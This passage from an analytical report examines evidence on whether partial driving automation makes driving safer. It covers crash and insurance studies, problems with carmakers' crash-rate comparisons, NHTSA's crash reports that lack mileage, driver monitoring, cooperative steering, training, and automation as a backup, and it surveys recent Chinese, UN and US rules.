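That interval is consistent with a large benefit or a large harm while the system was on, because it would have been off for much of the driving. If owners used it for 20% of their highway miles, and crashed at the same rate as the comparison cars when it was off, a 17% higher rate overall would mean an 85% higher rate with it on. At the other end of the interval, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on would fit the data. The study gives no good evidence that BMW's system made driving safer, but it can't show that the system made no difference.

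### Insurance claims and newer systems

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, had already studied the same cars in 2021 using insurance claims. Its data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US. For the Rogue, forward-collision warning and automatic braking were associated with 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT showed no further reduction.

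BMW and Mini cars with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. The larger reduction may not be due to automating speed, because Cicchino found that the cars with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking. On some models, the basic braking system worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction.

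These results are weaker evidence against a benefit than they seem. HLDI's insurance data do not show where a crash happened or whether the system was on. Cicchino reports that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates. Even if partial automation prevented all such crashes while it was on, using it for half the miles on those roads would prevent only about 3% of police-reported crashes. The share of insurance claims prevented would be smaller still, because claims include many bumps in parking lots. For the same reason, HLDI could easily miss an increase in highway crashes.

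The cars were also five to 11 years old when IIHS published the results in 2024. The long record makes the estimates more precise, but the systems were early designs that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems may detect more hazards and monitor the driver better. They may also give drivers more reason to trust them, especially if they allow hands-free driving. If reliability makes drivers inattentive, the effect should be easier to find in newer systems.

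Cicchino cites a 2022 study by Leslie and colleagues that compared GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system, and found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane-departure crash risk on highways. In a field study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This suggests that the system avoids some tense situations, but hard braking is an ambiguous measure of safety because a driver who fails to notice a stopped vehicle doesn't brake at all.

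IIHS president David Harkey concludes that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fairly describes the benefits IIHS has been able to measure, but it understates the risks because, unlike those features, partial automation requires drivers to watch it in case it fails to brake.

### Carmakers' own comparisons

Tesla has reported lower crash rates with Autopilot on than with it off. Its data have advantages over Cicchino's. Tesla can tell whether the system was on and how far its cars traveled with it on, whereas Cicchino knew only whether a car had the system. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas also avoids many of the differences between makes of car.

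Crash rates with and without a driver-assist system are hard to compare, mainly because of where people use the system. Interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, according to figures that Cicchino cites, so a mile on an interstate was about a third as likely to involve a crash as a mile on other roads. If people used a system only on interstates and it had no effect on safety, it would still seem to cut the crash rate by about 68% when its maker compared those miles with miles on all other roads.

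Cicchino describes how Goodall, a transportation researcher, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of highway driving. After the adjustment, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer together than Tesla had reported. This reduces Autopilot's apparent benefit, but it doesn't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous.

Drivers' choices about when to use automation can distort comparisons with manual driving, even on a single road. Cicchino notes that people use partial automation less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. If they also switch it off in heavy rain or confusing construction zones, the hardest miles will tend to be driven manually.

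Comparing a carmaker's vehicles with the national average can also mislead. The average includes many older cars, some without automatic emergency braking, so a new car might crash less often even if its partial automation did nothing to prevent crashes. The two crash rates may also rest on different definitions of a crash. If a company counted only crashes that deployed an airbag and compared them with all police-reported crashes, its cars would look safer than they are.

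The company also has to decide how recently before impact the system must have been on for a crash to count. Counting only crashes in which the system was still on at impact would leave out the Chinese exit-ramp crash, in which the system switched itself off shortly before the car hit the guardrail. A longer window would include that crash, but also more crashes like the one in Katy.

A carmaker's claim could still be true despite these problems. The company could address most of them by publishing crashes and miles for each type of road, with the system on and off, using a single definition of a crash. Without that breakdown, readers can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of the roads.

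### Mandatory crash reports without mileage

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, involve a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, deploy an airbag, or leave a vehicle needing a tow. It was a major improvement on relying on news reports, but the data can't be used to calculate a reliable crash rate.

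The crash data collected under the order do not include the miles driven with the system on. Suppose one company reports 2,000 crashes over four billion of those miles and another reports 40 over 40 million. The first company would look far worse from the number of crashes alone, even though it had one crash every two million miles and the second had one every million.

The NTSB found that Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between the start of the reporting order and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Some of that gap may be due to how many cars each company has on the road, how much their owners use the systems and how well the systems work, but much of it is probably due to how the companies learn about crashes.

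Tesla listed data sent wirelessly by its cars as the source for 83% of its crash reports. Ford's data programs do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. Since Ford took that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it is unlikely to hear about every crash that only needed a tow truck. A company that detects more of its crashes will therefore look worse in the database than one that detects fewer. The NTSB concludes that the database probably doesn't include every crash involving Level 2 systems.

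This mileage data has been missing for years. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and the miles driven with automated control systems on. By 2020 NHTSA had taken no appropriate action, and the NTSB classed its response as unacceptable. In 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes, but not miles. It has since requested monthly mileage in its visibility inquiry, but only from Tesla.

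### Whether crash records could test the strong claim

The studies so far make it doubtful that the early Nissan and BMW systems prevented many crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevented. They don't show that drivers would have been safer without partial automation, and they provide little evidence about the newest systems.

Crash investigations and crash records provide almost no evidence on whether greater reliability increases crashes, because none of them compares a system that fails often with one that fails rarely. Crash reports also can't be used to calculate the non-recovery rate, because failures that drivers catch usually leave no report. If a system's failures led to ten crashes, drivers might have failed to recover from ten failures out of 20 or ten out of 10,000.

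Researchers could use software updates to test the claim without observing every recovery. If an update made failures rarer and the same cars then crashed more often per mile on the same kinds of road, that would be good evidence that drivers had become worse at recovering. Researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as higher speeds, and give drivers time to get used to the improved system.

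A large carmaker's cars would cover enough miles for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in the crash rate, the carmaker would need enough miles before the update to record about 80 crashes, and as many miles after it. At one crash every 500,000 miles, that is about 40 million miles before and 40 million after. If 100,000 cars each covered 12,000 miles a year with the system on, together they would cover 40 million miles in less than two weeks.

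Fatal crashes are too rare for such a quick test. If one crash in 172 is fatal, the same comparison would need nearly seven billion miles before the update and as many after it. Those cars would take more than 11 years to cover both distances, and the carmaker would probably have replaced the software many times by then.

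## Measures that support recovery or stop relying on it

Carmakers can try to help drivers recover from failures without first knowing whether greater reliability increases crashes. They can try to keep drivers' eyes on the road, give drivers more of the driving to do, or stop relying on them in an emergency. Improving attention may not help a driver who is already looking at a stopped car and waiting for the system to brake.

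### Keeping eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

A simple driver monitoring system senses the small pulls of a driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it senses none for long enough, the car typically shows a message, then sounds a chime, and may finally slow down. Drivers can easily fool such a sensor. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes drivers who hung a weight on the wheel.

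The sensor can also be too slow even when drivers aren't cheating it. In October 2025, according to City News Service, a Changan Qiyuan A07 hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. The car had not detected the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, so a reminder set to appear after 15 seconds would have come too late.

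Cameras can check where the driver is looking. The National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) distinguishes conventional systems, which track the driver's gaze and head position, from contextual ones, which also track heart rate, how the driver is handling the car, and whether the driver has glanced toward hazards.

A conventional gaze timer can miss much inattention. BlueCruise's timer restarts after a forward glance of 0.2 seconds, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would never get an alert, despite watching the road only 4% of the time. A monitor that added up glances away from the road over the last half minute would catch this, but it might also alert a driver who was checking the mirrors in heavy traffic. A contextual system could in principle distinguish between these two drivers.

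In June 2026, NHTSA announced plans to compare the two kinds of system in a simulator. The agency wants 48 people to make four ten-minute drives each while reciting strings of numbers from a tablet. Only the last drive ends with the driver having to brake or otherwise act to avoid a crash. This is a sensible way to study a first emergency, but with one emergency per person, the study could detect only a large difference in crashes.

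Even a perfect gaze monitor would show only that the driver's eyes were on the road. On the Swedish test track, reminders kept drivers looking ahead, but more than a quarter of them still hit the obstacle.

The evidence on whether drivers should have to hold the wheel is mixed. Having to hold it made no clear difference on that track, but *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) found a large difference among students at Delft University of Technology. The students supervised a simulated car for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. The car failed to detect a fallen tree after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two.

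Ten of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel did not respond to the tree, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Both groups looked away from the road for about three-quarters of the drive, so holding the wheel did not make the students more watchful. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that it may have reminded them that they were responsible for driving.

Accidental steering could also explain the result. The researchers counted steering or braking recorded before the car reached the obstacle as a response. Eleven of the students with a hand on the wheel steered without braking, and some of them may have moved the wheel by accident, which students with both hands off the wheel could not do. The Swedish experiments counted crashes, which are a better measure of whether drivers recover.

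### Letting the driver share the steering

Some systems switch off their steering when the driver turns the wheel, while others keep helping while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. Engineers call the second design cooperative steering. It gives drivers something to do, and they don't have to switch the system back on after every small correction.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey by IIHS researcher Mueller of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow cooperative steering, but General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centering the car when the driver steers. Autopilot then stays off until the driver reactivates it, and Super Cruise resumes only after the driver returns the car to the middle of the lane and stops steering.

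The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. One video showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

| Answer | Clear road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
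| Would keep hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

The table compares owners of cooperative systems with other owners. The differences are relative, so the 48% in the last column could mean that 40% of one group and 21% of the other would keep their hands off the wheel, or 4% and 2%.

Mueller's plausible explanation is that if steering switches the system off, drivers may hesitate to intervene because reactivating it is a nuisance. But her survey can't show that the steering design caused the difference, because all the owners of cooperative systems had a Ford, Nissan or Infiniti, and all the others had a GM vehicle or a Tesla. Tesla buyers might trust automation more than Nissan buyers regardless of the steering design.

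The rule about holding the wheel is an unlikely explanation, because each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not. The two groups also gave similar answers about their hands when the road was clear, which supports Mueller's explanation. If one group simply liked driving hands-free more, the difference should have appeared there too. The steering answers fit her explanation less well. Their relative difference was largest on the clear road, where nothing required the driver to intervene, which looks more like a general habit than a response to danger.

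Most owners thought their system stayed on when they steered, even if it did not. Mueller therefore suggests that the design influences drivers without their knowing it. This is possible, since people can learn from repeated annoyance without being able to describe the cause. A carmaker could test this by giving drivers the same model, randomly assigning each driver to have cooperative steering on or off, and recording what they do.

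The survey question also described a danger anyone could see, a swerving trailer, which gives the driver a good reason to take the wheel. If the system misses a stopped car, the driver may need to brake, and cooperative steering doesn't make that easier. Drivers still have a reason to wait before braking if touching the brake switches the whole system off.

### Showing what the car perceives and intends

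Wang and colleagues tested whether drivers cope better with silent failures if they can see what the car has detected or where it plans to go. They put 48 drivers familiar with driver-assist features in a simulator that could project information onto their view of the road. One group saw colored boxes around the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

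Each driver then experienced six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. The car either drew no box around a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, or showed a path that ran into it. After each failure, drivers rated their trust in the system and how well they had understood what was happening (their situation awareness).

The table compares each display with no display. The last two columns come from a statistical model that separates the display's effect on taking over into a part that works through awareness and a part that doesn't. Positive numbers mean drivers were more likely to take over.

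| Display | Awareness (7-point scale) | Trust (ratings ran from 0 to 91) | Effect through awareness | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 higher | No significant difference | +0.43 | +0.01 |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher | +0.21 | −0.02 |

Showing detected objects seems the most promising choice. It raised drivers' awareness without significantly raising their trust. Awareness was also higher than when drivers saw both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues think the combined display may have overloaded drivers.

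The planned-path display is more worrying because it raised trust even though drivers had just seen it show a path that would hit something. Its two effects on taking over almost cancel out. The negative effect is too uncertain to show that the display did harm, but there is no good evidence that it helped. If the display makes drivers more trusting during the long stretches between failures, it could also make them less watchful.

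None of the displays had a significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. The evidence for a benefit is an indirect effect through awareness, which drivers rated after each event. Drivers who had just avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware than those who had just hit one, so taking over could have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading drivers to take over.

Lighting and hazard visibility affected whether drivers took over much more than displays did. The odds of taking over were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high when the hazard was visible from the start as when something hid it.

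The researchers also counted a takeover as a success once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. The simulator then stopped, so nobody had to complete the maneuver. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. To stop in time from 30 mph, a driver has to start braking hard about one second before the collision, so some of these successes might have been crashes on a real street.

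All the drivers had also practiced one silent failure with their display. An owner who goes years without a failure would have to notice a missing box among thousands of correct ones. They would still be monitoring for a rare signal, though this is easier if they are already looking at the hazard.

### Teaching drivers to expect failures

Simply telling drivers about a system's limits has worked poorly. The Volvo drivers in Sweden had learned that they would have to steer around objects in their lane, but some still waited for the car to do it.

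Experiencing failures seems to work better than hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. An operator also has time to check a diagnosis, whereas a driver has to respond to a missed hazard within seconds.

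The Delft students learned quickly too. Among those with their hands off the wheel, the number who did not respond fell from ten at the tree to two at the motorcycle, even though they had about two seconds to respond instead of five. But the motorcycle appeared only a minute after the tree, and Cabrall and colleagues do not expect the same improvement on real roads, where hazards are much further apart. In Ebinger and colleagues' study of trust, drivers had regained their trust within about ten minutes.

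How long the lesson lasts therefore matters as much as how well it works. Suppose drivers fail to recover from 5% of failures in the month after a training session and from 25% after that, once the lesson has worn off. With one session a year, the average would be about 23%. With monthly sessions it would be 5%, still above the 2% at which a system that fails every 10,000 miles would be as safe as unaided driving.

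Airlines regularly retrain their pilots in simulators, while most car buyers get no such training. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, draw on aviation's experience to argue for minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. Training could teach skills that drivers lack, such as pressing the accelerator to cancel false braking. It is a less convincing remedy for silent failures that happen once every several years, unless drivers repeat the training often.

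### Making the automation the backup

Another approach is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the automation steps in only when the person makes a mistake. A crash still requires both to fail, but the machine now monitors for rare events, and its monitoring doesn't get worse when nothing happens for a long time.

Suppose an engaged driver misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000 and the car's sensors miss one in 100. If the person drives with the car as backup, and their misses are independent, they hit one stopped vehicle in a million. If instead the car drives and the person supervises, but fails to recover from one in four of the car's misses, they hit one in 400, 25 times as many as the driver would hit alone.

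The numbers are invented. Fog or glare could make both miss the same vehicle, and a driver who counts on the backup may become less careful. But if the backup prevents half of all crashes, drivers would have to make twice as many dangerous mistakes to cancel the benefit.

Cabrall and colleagues built a version of this idea and compared it with supervised automation. Their 91 participants included students who steered for themselves while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With one type of backup, the car took control whenever a student looked away for too long. With the other, it did so only if the system also predicted that the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Some students could see when the backup was active, and others believed they were driving an ordinary car.

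The main result favors the backup. Students supervising the automation did not respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31%), whereas the researchers judged that those with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid only 3 of 102 (3%). Students with a backup also looked away for 54% of the drive, about the same as students driving with no automation, while those supervising looked away for 75%.

The collision results are less encouraging. The students with a backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while the 12 students driving without automation hit none. The researchers blamed 18 of the collisions on faults in how they had connected the eye tracker to the car. In another 19, the student tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. A programming error had made this harder, because students had to look at the road for four seconds, instead of the intended two, before the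 system counted them as attentive again. The motorcycle was only about two seconds away when it appeared.

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the version that also looked for danger cut unnecessary interventions without harming safety, because its drivers left the road no more often. But those drivers hit 33 of 50 obstacles, while drivers using the version that responded to gaze alone hit 12 of 52. The gaze-only version slowed the car more, which gave the student drivers more time, but they liked it less. The technical faults make it hard to draw conclusions about either design. They also show that a backup has to return control as soon as the driver tries to steer or brake, or it may prevent the recovery it is supposed to support.

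Hiding the backup did not clearly change how much students looked away. A carmaker would also probably struggle to keep such a feature secret from owners for long.

Automatic emergency braking is a simpler backup that many cars already have. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains a US rule from 2024 that would require it on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and brake for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

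The gap between those two speeds matters for partial automation because people mostly use it on highways. If a car starts braking with just enough distance to stop from 62 mph, but is traveling at 74.7 mph like the Ford in San Antonio, it will hit the obstacle at about 42 mph, which is a serious crash but much less severe than one at full speed.

Carmakers have challenged the rule in court, and the head of their trade group said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". Needless braking is a real problem, as the arithmetic of false alarms shows. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA has proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, though the extension is not final, despite the headline. The proposal would also add checks that the braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert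 the driver. Those checks would catch a broken sensor, but not a working one that fails to recognize a stopped truck.

### Removing the need for immediate recovery

Takeover requests spare Level 3 drivers from having to notice problems themselves, as long as the car detects them in time. If the car fails without issuing a request, nobody is watching, so nearly every failure that would cause a crash without driver intervention will cause one.

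The crash rate then has two main parts: takeover requests that drivers don't answer in time, and silent failures. Suppose a Level 3 car issues a request every 1,000 miles, drivers fail to respond safely to one request in 1,000, and each of those failures leads to a crash. Those missed requests cause one crash every million miles. To match an unaided driver who crashes every 500,000 miles, the car can have no more than one silent failure every million miles, even if nothing else causes a crash. A Level 2 car that failed silently 100 times as often could match the unaided driver only if its own driver recovered from 98% of the failures.

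If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car can slow down and stop by itself, so a missed request need not lead to a crash. But stopping in a highway lane can also be dangerous, as the San Antonio crash showed.

A Level 4 car has to reach safety by itself, so the same arithmetic applies to the car. If it reaches a limit every 1,000 miles, it can fail to handle one in 1,000 of those limits and still have room for one silent failure every million miles. A Level 4 car therefore doesn't necessarily have to detect hazards better than a Level 3 car, which already has to detect nearly all of them, but it does need a safe way out of every situation it can't handle.

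China has set a standard for both levels that takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the car must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or using a phone. If attentive drivers crashed once every million miles, a carmaker's car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure for the carmaker to be 95% confident that its failure rate was no higher than those drivers' crash rate.

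According to 聯合新聞網's *自駕安全 陸公布強制國家標準…明年7月上路*, a Taiwanese news report, Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver can take over. The monitor can detect a driver who has fallen asleep and would not answer a takeover request, but it does nothing about silent failures.

The United States has no equivalent performance standard. In July 2026, NHTSA announced $5 million for a three-year project to gather the data for one, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

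### What rules and ratings require

At Level 2, rules and ratings mostly assess the car and its safeguards, not whether ordinary drivers recover when the system misses a hazard.

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) is the test protocol behind its ratings. Its criteria include how the car monitors the driver, how its reminders escalate, and whether it allows cooperative steering. To check cooperative steering, a tester gently steers the car from one side of the lane to the other and sees whether the system stays on. The ratings give carmakers a reason to improve features that buyers rarely compare. They don't measure how often the system fails to detect a stopped vehicle, so a car could score well and still depend on its driver to notice every stopped vehicle.

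The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations issued Regulation 171, on systems that assist the driver with steering and speed, in March 2024. 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's report of a ministry statement, summarizes the regulation's requirements for what the system does, how it communicates with the driver and how it responds to failures, as well as its provision for checks on cars already in use. Requiring a response to a failure can help only when the car detects it. Checks on cars in use could also reveal silent failures if carmakers look for hazards that the driver avoided and the system missed.

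China's Level 2 standard takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements for detecting the driver's state and informing users are more detailed than the UN regulation's, and it adds track tests with set conditions for passing. It covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard also requires user training, and that examiners will combine track tests with road trials and a review of documents.

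The track tests should make failures rarer, at least for the hazards they include. Road trials are less likely to find the rare failures that matter most. If a system has one failure every 10,000 miles on average, a 500-mile trial has about a 5% chance of encountering one. Neither kind of test measures the non-recovery rate unless the examiners use ordinary drivers and let the system fail without warning, and the ministry did not mention such a test in its summary.

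The standard also requires cars to record data, which Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) says will help investigators trace what happened in a crash. That would address a problem from the BlueCruise investigations, where one car had saved only two seconds of some of the data investigators needed. Software updates can also change how often a car fails and how. Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese carmakers' association, told City News Service that under the new standards any update that affects automated driving must go through safety validation, including road tests.

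The European safety-rating program Euro NCAP tests highway assistance under one protocol, *Assisted Driving* (2026), and tests separately whether the car detects an inattentive driver, under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). Good results on both would be reassuring, but they can't show how a driver who passes the attention check responds when the car misses something.

US regulators have done less about Level 2 supervision. NHTSA plans to study driver monitoring, but the study imposes no requirement. The two changes to vehicle standards that the agency announced in late October 2026 concern tires and the lamps on automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

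A regulator could test recovery directly by recruiting ordinary owners who had used the system for months, letting them drive on a closed track, and having the car ignore a soft dummy vehicle without warning. Each owner could take the test only once. If 149 owners took it and all of them recovered, the regulator could be 95% confident that drivers recover from at least 98% of such failures. A sample of 149 is about twice the number of people who drove toward an obstacle on the Swedish test track.
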